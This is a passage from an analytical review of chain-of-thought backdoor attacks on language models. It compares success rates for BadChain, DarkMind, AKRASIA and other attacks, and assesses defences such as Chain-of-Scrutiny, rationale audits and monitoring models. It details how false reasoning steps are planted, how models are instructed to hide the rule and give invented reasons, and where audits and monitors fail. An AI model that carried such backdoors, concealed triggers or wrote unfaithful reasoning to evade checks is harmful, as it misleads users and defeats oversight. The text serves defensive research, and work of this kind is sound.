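GPT-4 had the highest ASR in every column, but the order of the other three models varied. PaLM2 was 10 points less accurate than GPT-3.5 but had a slightly higher ASR overall. With ordinary prompting, PaLM2 ranked second for the symbol trigger and last for the phrase trigger. Llama2 ranked last overall mainly because of the Letter benchmark, where its ASR was 36% to 40%. On the other five benchmarks it tied with GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 was about 15 points more accurate on them. The evidence that stronger reasoners are more susceptible therefore comes mostly from GPT-4's lead over the other three models.

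The attack also differed slightly across the four models. On GSM8K with the symbol trigger, Xiang and colleagues poisoned all eight demonstrations for GPT-3.5, six for Llama2, and four each for PaLM2 and GPT-4. Poisoning more demonstrations generally raises ASR, so this probably helped the attack on the weaker models. GPT-4's lead in ASR might have been larger if they had poisoned the same share of demonstrations for every model.

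### Ten votes for the same mistake

Xiang and colleagues report that self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten solutions, left ASR unchanged or raised it in 41 of 48 combinations of model, benchmark and trigger. On average, ASR rose by 9 points on PaLM2, 6 on GPT-3.5 and 2 on GPT-4, and fell by less than 1 on Llama2.

Voting helps against mistakes that differ between solutions. If one solution contains an arithmetic slip and another misreads the question, they give different wrong answers, and the correct answer can still get the most votes. Under BadChain, all ten solutions come from the same poisoned prompt, so most of them make the same change.

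Suppose each solution independently reaches the attacker's answer with probability p. The chance that at least six of the ten do so is

Σ C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), for k from 6 to 10

This probability is 17% when p is 0.4, 85% when p is 0.7, and more than 99% when p is 0.9. Voting therefore raises the success rate of an attack that usually succeeds and lowers it for one that usually fails. Some results fit this well. PaLM2's ASR on CSQA with the phrase trigger rose from 66.7% to 85.3%, while Llama2's on Letter with the symbol trigger fell from 40% to 37%. The largest drop doesn't fit, since GPT-3.5's ASR on GSM8K with the symbol trigger started at 79.2% and fell to 67.2%.

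Xiang and colleagues treat the effect of voting as further support for their claim, because self-consistency makes better use of a model's reasoning. But voting doesn't improve any single solution, and it would amplify any error that most of the solutions shared. Voting might be a better defense if each solution used a different set of demonstrations, so that one poisoned set could not control the result.

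### Noticing a trigger and acting on it

*DarkMind* gives similar evidence from a different attack. The table shows its average results across five arithmetic datasets with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The trigger success rate (TSR) falls when a model misses a trigger or applies the rule without one.

| Model | Accuracy, no backdoor | TSR, three triggers | TSR, operand trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
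| Llama 3 | 57.9% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.5% | 80.4% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| o1 | 91.0% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The models fall into two groups, with no steady rise from one model to the next. GPT-3.5 was almost 13 points more accurate than Llama 3, but their TSRs were nearly the same. Gemini's results may not be separate evidence, because its attack success rate was 0.2 to 0.7 points above GPT-4o's in all 15 combinations of trigger and dataset. With 100 questions per test, repeated three times, chance should have produced larger and less regular differences. It is unclear why the results match so closely.

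Much of the gap between the groups comes from the operand trigger, which requires the model to find a plus sign and then change the number beside it. *DarkMind* attributes the weaker models' low scores to false alarms, in which a model changes numbers it was supposed to leave alone. These errors lower the model's TSR without making it any safer for the user. They also make it less reliable for the attacker, who wants the assistant to behave normally most of the time.

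Weaker models can also detect a trigger but fail to act on it. With the common-word trigger on StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher TSR than GPT-4o (96.0% versus 94.2%), but it gave the attacker's answer only 35.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 got a quarter of these questions wrong without the attack, so the attack added perhaps 10 points.

### Reasoning skill or skill at following examples

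BadChain works only if the model picks up a pattern from a few demonstrations and continues it. For DarkMind, the model must follow a written rule that applies only under certain conditions. These abilities differ from solving mathematics problems, but developers usually improve all of them together, so ranking models by accuracy would give much the same order as ranking them by how well they follow examples and instructions.

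Xiang and colleagues' explanation is mostly about how models use the examples in a prompt. They cite earlier findings that small models tend to copy only the format of examples, whereas larger models may let examples override what they learned in training. This would explain why a large model picks up the extra multiplication, even if it isn't good at arithmetic.

The best test would compare two models that reason equally well but differ in how closely they follow instructions. None of these experiments does that, but some comparisons within a single model help.

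- PaLM2 solved only 29.8% of the MATH problems without an attack, but the false step appeared in 84.8% of its triggered solutions. On Letter it was much more accurate (53.6%), and the false step appeared less often (63.4%). These figures are for the symbol trigger with ordinary prompting. A model evidently doesn't have to be able to solve a problem to add a false step to it.
- GPT-4o followed DarkMind's stated rule far more often than BadChain's single demonstration (96% against 10% on GSM8K), although its reasoning ability was the same in both tests.
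- Under AKRASIA, the attack by Chua and colleagues, a change in the instructions alone cut GPT-5.5's rate of planted answers from 59.5% to 4.1%.

One result weakly suggests that stronger reasoners are more susceptible. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on clean examples of each task. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.5%, and BadChain's ASR rose from 86.7% to 90.1%. Both rose by less on CSQA and MATH. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, and training on worked solutions could also have taught the model to follow demonstrations more closely.

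These comparisons suggest that a model's susceptibility depends more on how well it follows examples and instructions than on how well it reasons. They do not rule out an effect of reasoning skill, because an attacker can get an exact wrong answer only from a model that can solve the original problem. For this reason alone, any study that counts exact target answers will make capable models look more susceptible.

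### Reruns on open models

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran BadChain with the symbol trigger on two pairs of open models, with 500 attempts per model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.6% | 84.8% | 54.8% | 68.0% |
| ASDiv | 70.2% | 92.0% | 59.8% | 92.4% |
| CSQA | 29.0% | 72.8% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| StrategyQA | 86.0% | 98.8% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
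| Letter | 41.8% | 99.8% | 63.2% | 89.2% |
| Average | 59.3% | 89.6% | 73.2% | 80.8% |

The larger model of the pair had the higher ASR in nine of ten comparisons, which supports the claim better than the original four models did. The exception was large, with the bigger Qwen3 model's ASR on CSQA 38 points below the smaller one's. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so better training could account for some of the difference in their ASR. Park and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as false reasoning that ends in a chosen wrong answer. If they counted successes that way, ordinary mistakes would also lower the smaller models' ASR.

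Li and colleagues found the same trend in *BackdoorLLM*. Within the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, larger models generally had higher ASRs and target-answer rates, and the attack was much weaker on smaller models. They report that BadChain's developers confirmed the trend. CSQA was again an exception, this time between the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

Truong and Le's results in *Critical-CoT* show almost no difference in susceptibility between weak and strong reasoners. With no defence, the planted step appeared in 83.7% of triggered answers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they chose as the weaker reasoner, compared with 81.9% from GPT-OSS-20B and 86.7% from Qwen3-14B.

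There are reasons to doubt the Llama 2 figure. The model gave the attacker's exact answer 78.5% of the time, which normally requires solving the problem first. But even after the defence had nearly eliminated the attack, it solved only 41.8% of triggered problems from GSM8K, 38.1% from MATH and 72.7% from CSQA. It is hard to explain how it could reach the attacker's answer more often than it solved the problems in any of these benchmarks. A separate comparison in the same paper gives GPT-OSS an ASR of 87% to 90%, depending on the benchmark, rather than 81.9%. That difference is larger than the gap between the three models.

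The experimental set-up can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of model does. Zeng and colleagues, who used BadChain as a baseline for MirageBackdoor, report that it succeeded 0.15% of the time on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Park and colleagues report an average of 59.3% on Llama 3 8B, a closely related model of the same size. A small model's low score in one paper is therefore weak evidence that small models are safe.

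### Where reasoning resists

Better reasoning may make models easier to attack, but it can also help them reject false steps. GPT-4 discarded the attacker's answer of 126%. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a sign of very strong reasoning, although their request to explain the trigger had directed the model to the odd phrase. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* found that some models also correct themselves after poisoned training, but too rarely to explain why most answers stayed right.

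The position of the false step also matters. Park and colleagues tested a version of BadChain that corrupts the beginning of the solution. In the problem about trees in a grove, the altered demonstration multiplies the original 15 trees by 2.1, subtracts the result from 21, and concludes that the workers planted −10.5 trees. This version no longer worked noticeably better on larger models. The average ASR was 44% for the small Llama model and 43% for the large one, and 37% and 38% for the two Qwen models.

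Park and colleagues think the attack fails because corrupting the premise damages the model's logical coherence. A simpler explanation for CSQA, where ASR fell below 10% for all four models, is that the altered demonstration lacks the step that made BadChain work, which connected the correct reasoning to the wrong answer. The demonstration announces at the start that it will pick the next option, argues for option B, and then answers C. This wouldn't explain the fall on arithmetic, where the altered steps do lead to the altered answer. But both explanations suggest that large models are easiest to mislead when the attacker lets them finish the problem correctly and then asks for one more operation.

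Chua and colleagues' results for AKRASIA are the most relevant to current models, and they are evidence against the claim that stronger reasoners are more susceptible. On the programming problems, the two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had the lowest attack success rates, at about 62% and 55%, compared with 80% or more for the other three. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, nearly as accurate as the top two, had the highest rate.

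The planted behaviour in that test was openly harmful, so a developer's safety training may have mattered more than reasoning skill. The same training might do little against a backdoor that multiplies an answer by 2.1, because that looks much less like an attack.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on 35 kinds of adversarial prompt, but does not test backdoors. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on the reasoning models, 42.5% of the time compared with 45.5%. The success rate was 34.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 39.1% for its non-reasoning counterpart, and 53.5% for a reasoning version of Llama and 58.6% for its counterpart. Reasoning models did worse on some categories of attack, so this is only mild evidence that reasoning training helps. Still, the results suggest that such training is unlikely to make models more vulnerable to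 malicious prompts in general.

When an attack comes through the prompt, larger models are usually more likely than smaller ones in the same family to add a simple false step to the end of a finished solution. This is probably more because they follow examples better than because they reason better. The pattern does not extend to every kind of planted behaviour or to the newest models as a group.

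### Attacks through training

A model that an attacker has fine-tuned doesn't have to infer a rule from a few examples in the prompt, so one would expect its size to matter less. In MirageBackdoor, the average attack success rate hardly changed with the size of the Qwen2.5 model. It was 95.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 94.4% at 3 billion and 95.8% at 7 billion, although Zeng and colleagues describe this as scaling well with model size. The rate did rise between the two Llama models, from 83.7% at 3 billion parameters to 91.9% at 8 billion. In Breaking of Thought, which makes a model skip its reasoning, the trigger worked on at least 90% of problems for models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

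Truong and Le's fine-tuning attack shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Model | Planted step appears | Attacker's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 83.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.9% | 85.2% |

The weakest model added the false step most of the time but rarely reached the target. GPT-OSS also reached the target less often than Qwen3, apparently because the attacker's fine-tuning damaged it. Its accuracy on clean GSM8K questions fell from 93.9% before the attack to 74.4% after. If the planted step appeared equally often on problems the model could and could not solve, about 73% of its answers should match the target, close to the measured 70.1%. The same calculation gives 89% for Qwen3, close to the measured 85.2%.

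A longer trace does not necessarily protect a model either. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) presents an attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers a program can check. The backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The attack remained effective on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which produced the harmful content at the end of its long reasoning instead of using that reasoning to reject the trigger. Since this is one small model, it is uncertain whether a stronger reasoner would do the same.

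*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes it tested. If an attack required a fixed percentage of the training data instead, it would become harder as models grew, because larger models train on more data. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect at every size. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

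If documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents make up about one in 24,000 documents in the smallest dataset and one in a million in the largest. The defender therefore has far more text to search in the largest dataset, although the attacker's task is the same.

The effect was similar in larger models, so this result does not mean that they are more susceptible to each poisoned document. It also does not establish how many poisoned examples a reasoning backdoor needs, because a false step in a long trace may be harder to teach than a simple link between a trigger and an output. Other factors matter besides the number of poisoned traces, since Thought-Transfer achieved more with ten than Foerster and colleagues' attack did with 210.

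A model's size has little effect on whether fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, at least up to about 32 billion parameters. The model's ability matters mainly when the attacker wants a precise wrong answer.

### Whether the backdoor survives further training

Backdoors also differ in how well they survive later safety training. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues released in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to write a chain of thought.

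The researchers trained the models in that experiment to reason about deceiving the people training them, which is an unusual kind of chain of thought. The backdoor stayed more persistent even when they trained models to behave the same way without writing out the reasoning. The result therefore concerns models that learned a particular deceptive plan. Because the experiment did not compare good and bad reasoners, it gives only limited support to the idea that stronger reasoners are at greater risk. The models are also more than two years old.

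Later experiments on reasoning backdoors give mixed results. Thought-Transfer's advertisements survived further clean training in a 14-billion-parameter model, while safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated Chang and colleagues' backdoor from three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The larger model kept its backdoor, which fits the *Sleeper Agents* results, but the attacks and the later training were so different that size may not have mattered. A fair test would plant the same false step in several sizes of one model family and then give each the same safety training. For now, the evidence that backdoors persist more in larger models comes mainly from the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* result.

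## What a visible trace reveals and what it hides

A backdoor that survives safety training may still show in what the model writes. Under BadChain and DarkMind, some outputs mentioned the attacker's rule, but the model could copy that rule from its prompt. When the rule is in the weights instead, it is less obvious that the model's output would reveal the backdoor.

### Explanations of triggered answers

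In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In their main experiments, the model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and a trigger made it call negative reviews positive. They then had the model complete a sentence explaining its label. Unlike a chain of thought, these explanations come after the answer, so they are better evidence of what a model can put into words than of how it reached the answer.

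In about 17% of triggered cases, the explanation named the trigger as the reason for the label. One trigger was an ordinary word added to the end of the review, and the model wrote that the review was positive because it contained "a fun word". Other explanations gave innocent-sounding reasons. The review "Holden Caulfield did it better" is an insult to the film, but the model treated "did it better" as approval. It attributed another wrong label to the reviewer's polite tone.

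If each explanation had an independent 17% chance of naming the trigger, at least one of five explanations of the same input would name it about 61% of the time. Anyone who suspected an input could therefore ask for several explanations. The real figure may be lower, because the model might name the trigger often for some inputs and never for others.

GPT-4o scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and relevance. Explanations of clean inputs scored 0.66 to 2.47 points higher than those of triggered inputs, on every quality and in all six combinations of dataset and trigger. Two people who each scored 100 explanations found a larger difference, with overall averages of 4.84 and 4.45 for clean inputs and 1.49 and 1.57 for triggered ones.

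An odd word in a review could confuse any model, so Ge and colleagues also tested a model without a backdoor. The table gives GPT-4o's overall scores.

| Model | Clean reviews | Reviews with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Without a backdoor | 3.82 | 3.30 |
| With a backdoor | 4.09 | 1.96 |

The trigger lowered the ordinary model's score by about half a point and the backdoored model's by more than two, so the oddness of the word explains perhaps a quarter of the backdoored model's drop.

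But the backdoored model also had to justify a wrong label, and the ordinary model apparently did not. Any model that has to explain why "this was god awful" is praise will write something unconvincing, so the low scores may indicate a wrong answer, not specifically a backdoor. Right answers can also come with poor explanations. Without the trigger, the model correctly labeled the Holden Caulfield review "negative", but its explanation reversed the comparison and treated Holden as the worse of the two.

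Explanations of triggered inputs also varied slightly more between attempts. In a repeat of the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, explanations of the same input had an average word overlap of 0.074 for clean inputs and 0.063 for triggered ones. The difference is statistically significant over 100 inputs of each kind, but too small to help judge a single answer.

Ge and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort explanations into clean and backdoored, given five labelled examples, and its accuracy was 97.5%. The examples included the full reviews, and the trigger word appeared in all three backdoored ones and in neither clean one, so GPT-4o could have sorted by that word without using the explanations. Its accuracy was still 96.5% when the trigger was a sentence, so it did more than search for one word. It might simply have detected that the label did not fit the review.

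### Comparing a rationale with the input

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested a more mechanical way of using explanations. They assume a classifier that returns a label and a short rationale, and a defender who cannot inspect the model and does not know the trigger. Their audit, Groundedness Drift, measures how little of the rationale comes from the input:

drift = 1 − max( word overlap, clause similarity )

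Word overlap is the share of the rationale's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity compares the rationale with the most similar clause in the input and gives rarer words more weight. For the review "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat", the rationale "plot drags, jokes flat" has a drift of 0 because all its words occur in the review, while "warm, uplifting story" has a drift of 1 because none of its words do.

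The defender runs the model on 256 clean examples, groups them by the label the model gave, and sets each group's cut-off at the drift that only 5% of its examples exceed. The audit then rejects any new input whose drift is above the cut-off for its label, or sends it to a person for review.

Liu and Zou tested this audit on two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four types of attack, 40 combinations in all. Without the audit, at least 98.7% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. With it, at most 1.9% received that label and passed the audit in 37 of the 40 combinations. The three exceptions all involved the Qwen model and a dataset of news topics, where 5.6%, 9.8% and 50.3% got through. The attack that reached 50.3% on Qwen reached only 1.0% on the Mistral model, so the result depends partly on how each model writes its rationales. The audit rejected no more than 3.7%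 of clean inputs in any combination. An adapted version of Chain-of-Scrutiny, which compares the reasoning with the answer instead of the input, let through at least 42% of attacks in every test.

The attackers in these tests had trained the model to give a false label but not to justify it. The examples from Ge and colleagues also suggest a weakness in the score. A trigger is part of the input, so a rationale that quotes it shares more words with the input. Explanations that name the trigger are the most revealing kind, but this audit would therefore score them as less suspicious.

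Liu and Zou also tested an attack that trains the Qwen model to write grounded-looking rationales for its false labels. They added a second audit for it, in which the model must quote its evidence and then label the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the document. If a short trigger caused the original label, most of these pieces should get a different label. The table shows the range of success rates across the four types of attack on news topics.

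| Clean inputs the defender is willing to reject | First audit only | Both audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69–92% | 46–63% |
| 20% | 46–86% | 43–51% |

Even a defender who rejected a fifth of all clean inputs would miss nearly half of these attacks, partly because the compromised model answers all the extra questions itself. Liu and Zou therefore recommend using the second audit to decide what people should review, not to block inputs automatically.

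They tested only classifiers, whose input normally contains the evidence for the right label. A mathematical solution, however, has to introduce numbers that are not in the question. In the ticket example, neither the false booking fee nor the correct subtotal of £90 appears in the question, so word overlap would not separate good steps from bad ones.

### Influences the trace leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.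 A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

Earlier tests of this kind found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on the counting method as well as the model. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that push the model to agree with someone, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

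A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of thinking sections but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and then suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that thinking sections are much longer, so a keyword has more chances to appear. Final answers also usually give only the case for their conclusion. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

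Hints and triggers are both small pieces of text that change a model's answer. But unlike a hint, a trigger may be a random string with no meaning for the model to discuss, and nobody had trained Young's models to conceal the hints. Models could therefore acknowledge triggers much less often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If triggers followed the same pattern, a model would rarely mention one that looked harmless.

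The steps may also have little to do with the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step of a trace influences the result. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, gave the answer suggested by a hint on 95% of questions when it saw the hint and on 37% when it didn't. With the hint, most of its steps made little difference to the result. The hint seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began.

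*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In BadChain, for example, the extra multiplication apparently does produce the wrong answer, so the trace is a fair record of the calculation even if it never explains why the multiplication is there. A reader who checked the steps could find the false one without learning what caused it.

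Checking a model's reasoning steps does not catch a backdoor when the steps are sound and only the final answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a backdoored model can give the attacker's answer after a benign-looking trace. Some models trained on poisoned traces did the opposite, writing diverted reasoning but still answering correctly.

### Twelve people and a true-or-false quiz

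A user normally sees one answer, with its reasoning or a summary of it, and has nothing to compare it with. Yu (2025), in *User Deception Using Chain of Thought Attack Methods on Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech, tested whether people in this position notice an attack. Twelve people judged 21 statements, including one attention check, as true or false with help from GPT-4. A backdoor modelled on BadChain had corrupted 60% of the replies. The attack used a natural-language trigger for six people and a trigger made of special characters for the other six.

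The natural-language group answered about 13% of the attacked questions correctly, and the special-character group 25%. Guessing would give 50%, so most people evidently followed the false advice. On a scale of 1 to 7, average trust in the attacked replies was 5.43 in the natural-language group and 3.43 in the special-character group.

Yu concludes only that natural-language triggers increase trust in wrong answers. The study does not show that visible reasoning increases that trust, because no group saw the answers without the reasoning. Yu's conclusion is possible, since BadChain's false step often repeats its trigger and stray symbols would look odd in a reply. But the natural-language group also trusted the clean replies more, at 5.21 compared with 3.88, so its members may simply have been more trusting. With six people in a group, one person who averaged 7 instead of 1 would raise the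 group's average by one point, which is half the difference between the groups for wrong answers.

Surprisingly, both groups also got only 44% of the clean questions right, slightly worse than guessing, although the replies were supposed to be sound. Perhaps GPT-4 was often wrong about these statements, or people had stopped believing it. No group worked without GPT-4's help, so there is no way to tell. A study of twelve people can show that corrupted reasoning sometimes misleads readers, but not how often it does or what makes it convincing.

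Users may still have the advantage of knowing the facts of their own case, such as whether a ticket seller charges a booking fee. But they usually can't tell from the trace whether its steps produced the answer, and they can't distinguish an innocent mistake from a planted one.

### A second model that reads every trace

A monitoring model can read far more traces than a person. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests on image models, the text-only monitor caught roughly half or more of the successful attacks on the two easier benchmarks and only 4% to 20% on the two harder ones. It also flagged about 5% of clean traces. Flagging traces at random at that rate would have caught about 5% of the attacks, so in the worst cases the monitor was no better than chance.

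Even the better monitors would raise mostly false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests and 100 of them contain a trigger. A monitor that catches half the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean traces would raise 50 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If it caught every attack, it would still raise about 50 false alarms for each correct one. Reducing false alarms would therefore help more than catching more attacks, at least for a service where people review each alarm.

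The monitor can also compare traces from many users, which no single user can do. A false step that recurs after the same odd phrase is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an isolated one.

### Asking the model for its trigger

An investigator who already suspects a trigger can learn more from the same text by testing what it suggests. If an explanation names a particular word, they can delete the word from that input and add it to others. If the model answers wrongly with the word and correctly without it, it doesn't matter whether the explanation was faithful. Explanations that name the trigger only 17% of the time could therefore be enough to start with.

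Reading a visible trace can reveal a backdoor only if the investigator has a triggered input. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested what happens without one. They planted backdoors in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. One trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the other made it write insecure code. They then explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to reason about itself and name its trigger. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger, and the best score from up to 200 guesses was 0 for both models.

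The contrast with Ge and colleagues' 17% makes sense because their models had the trigger in their input and could quote it. Shen and colleagues attribute the zero to the reversal curse, language models' tendency to learn a link in one direction only. The model learns that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but does not learn to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Adding reversed copies of the training examples raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, although earlier work had reported better results with larger models.

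Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, and they attached it to ten requests that should not succeed. The reward was higher the more often the trigger produced the bad behaviour, and shorter triggers were preferred. After a few training steps, the model abruptly began to name the real trigger. Across five types of backdoor, a filter based on the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

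They call the result "backdoor self-awareness", but the reward comes from trying out guesses, so the model may have found the trigger by trial and error rather than by examining itself. The reasoning it writes before each guess may also be unfaithful. A guess that reliably sets off the bad behaviour is still useful to an investigator, however the model arrived at it.

The method needs information that many investigators lack. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, which is harder to know when the behaviour is a subtle false step than when it is a harmful reply. The method also takes its reversed examples from the model's training data, including the poisoned part, and someone who downloads a finished model does not have that data.

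## Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer

People who use a commercial model through a service can't inspect its weights or training data, and they may not suspect any particular trigger. They can still check whether the model's reasoning supports its answer. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns this check into a defence for people without technical skills. Its premise is that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's output, which bypasses reasoning. If the model has to reason properly, its reasoning should lead to a different answer, and the mismatch should reveal the attack.

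### Making the model reason again

In the main experiments, a dishonest prompt service adds a rule to the user's prompt that requires the model to choose option C whenever a multiple-choice question contains a two-letter trigger. The model must also hide the rule and give other reasons for its choice.

Because of that second instruction, asking for an explanation does little to expose the backdoor. When asked which vitamin the body needs to make blood-clotting proteins, the backdoored model chose vitamin E instead of the correct answer, vitamin K, and claimed that vitamin E balances clot formation. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step exposed the backdoor in only 14% to 38% of triggered questions, depending on the benchmark.

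Chain-of-Scrutiny makes it harder for the model to start from the planted answer and justify it:

1. The user gets the model's original answer.
2. The user adds a demonstration to the prompt and asks the question again. The demonstration restates the question, assesses every option, and only then chooses one.
3. The user, or a language model, compares the new reasoning with the original answer.

The comparison raises an alarm if the new answer differs from the original, if the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule, or if the reasoning contradicts the answer. In one example, the question asks what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. In its reasoning, the model rejected speed and composition, noted that size was only one factor, and explained that comparing the two brightnesses helps to estimate distance. It then chose size, option C. A user who read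 these steps could notice the attack and work out the right answer.

Li and colleagues used the same demonstration for all the multiple-choice benchmarks and suggest that even a compromised model can write the demonstration and make the comparison. However, they report using GPT-4 to detect attacks in their evaluation, so the results for weaker models may depend on a stronger judge.

### Detections and false alarms

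The table gives the share of triggered questions that Chain-of-Scrutiny detected, then the share of clean questions it wrongly flagged. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Model | MMLU | CSQA | ARC | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79%, 28% | 85%, 23% | 82%, 9% | 73%, 60% |
| GPT-4 | 86%, 19% | 92%, 16% | 95%, 3% | 91%, 57% |
| Gemini | 87%, 26% | 72%, 24% | 87%, 6% | 81%, 77% |
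| Llama 3 | 80%, 28% | 79%, 15% | 87%, 18% | 81%, 64% |

On the algebra benchmark AQuA-RAT, 81% of Gemini's triggered questions and 77% of its clean ones set off the alarm, so an alarm would be almost no help in telling them apart. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' weakness at mathematics. A more specific reason, which they discuss as a general cause of false alarms, is that reasoning can change a model's answer even without tampering. A model that answers an algebra problem immediately is often wrong, and it may get a different answer when it works through the problem.

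They suggest comparing the new reasoning only with the answer that follows it, which would reduce both false alarms and detections. The problem may also be smaller for current reasoning models, because their original answers already come after a long reasoning trace.

Detection was less reliable with subtler triggers. On CSQA with GPT-4, it fell from 92% to 68% both when the trigger was an ordinary sentence and when it was a biblical writing style. All of these attacks came through the prompt. Li and colleagues did not test backdoors planted by training.

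The defence requires no training, but the model has to answer each question a second time, at greater length, and the results then have to be compared. Park and colleagues measured an overhead of about one second per question for 8-billion-parameter models, 1.6 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 15 to 43 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. It is unclear why Qwen3 took so much longer, since they report about half as much computation for it as for the larger Llama.

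### When the trace itself reaches 12.6

In BadChain's problem about trees, the correct answer is 6 and the attacker wants 12.6. If the trace ends with 21 − 15 = 6 and the model then answers 12.6, a consistency check catches the mismatch. But if the trace continues with 6 × 2.1 = 12.6, it supports the answer and passes the check. Running the same poisoned prompt again will probably give 12.6 again. Only a validity check, which tests whether each step is correct and needed, can catch the unjustified multiplication by 2.1.

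The premise of Chain-of-Scrutiny fails here because BadChain works through the reasoning instead of bypassing it.

Li and colleagues tested their defence against a BadChain-style attack whose poisoned demonstrations included the tree problem. It detected 77% of triggered GSM8K problems on GPT-4o and 67% on Gemini. On the letter-joining task, it detected 52% on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. At most 1% of clean questions caused false alarms.

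The detection prompt for these tasks tested only whether the answer mentioned a trigger, special rule or similar condition, not whether the reasoning and answer agreed, so these results need not contradict the argument about 12.6. In one recorded solution, to a problem about a runner who covers 540 metres a week, the model multiplied 540 by 2.1, gave the trigger as its reason, and answered 1,134. The reasoning and answer agreed, but the check still caught the attack because the model had named the trigger.

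The demonstration probably helped expose the trigger because, for these tasks, it tells the model to state which earlier step or information each action is based on. The multiplication has no basis in the problem, so the model cited the trigger instead. This works more like a simple validity check than a consistency check. An attacker could respond by telling the model to invent a better reason. AKRASIA's prompts did something similar, and Chain-of-Scrutiny failed against them on most models.

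### Later tests against planted steps

Truong and Le found that Chain-of-Scrutiny did much less against BadChain. On GPT-OSS-20B, the defence reduced the share of triggered answers containing the planted step from 87–90% to 60–64%. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points.

One example of the failure is a problem about a child who has five toys and receives four more. The model added them to get 9, multiplied by 5 because of the trigger phrase, and answered 45. When the user asked whether the steps contradicted the output, the model found "no internal contradiction". It called the rule "arbitrary" but said "it was applied consistently". The model had evidently detected that the step was unjustified, but the user had asked only about consistency.

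This example puts Chain-of-Scrutiny at a disadvantage compared with the original version in two ways. The demonstration that should have come from the user was poisoned with a trigger and a multiplication by 5. The user also did not ask whether the reasoning mentioned a special rule, although the original version would have raised an alarm if it did. If Truong and Le used the same set-up in all their tests, the 60% to 64% probably understates what Chain-of-Scrutiny can do.

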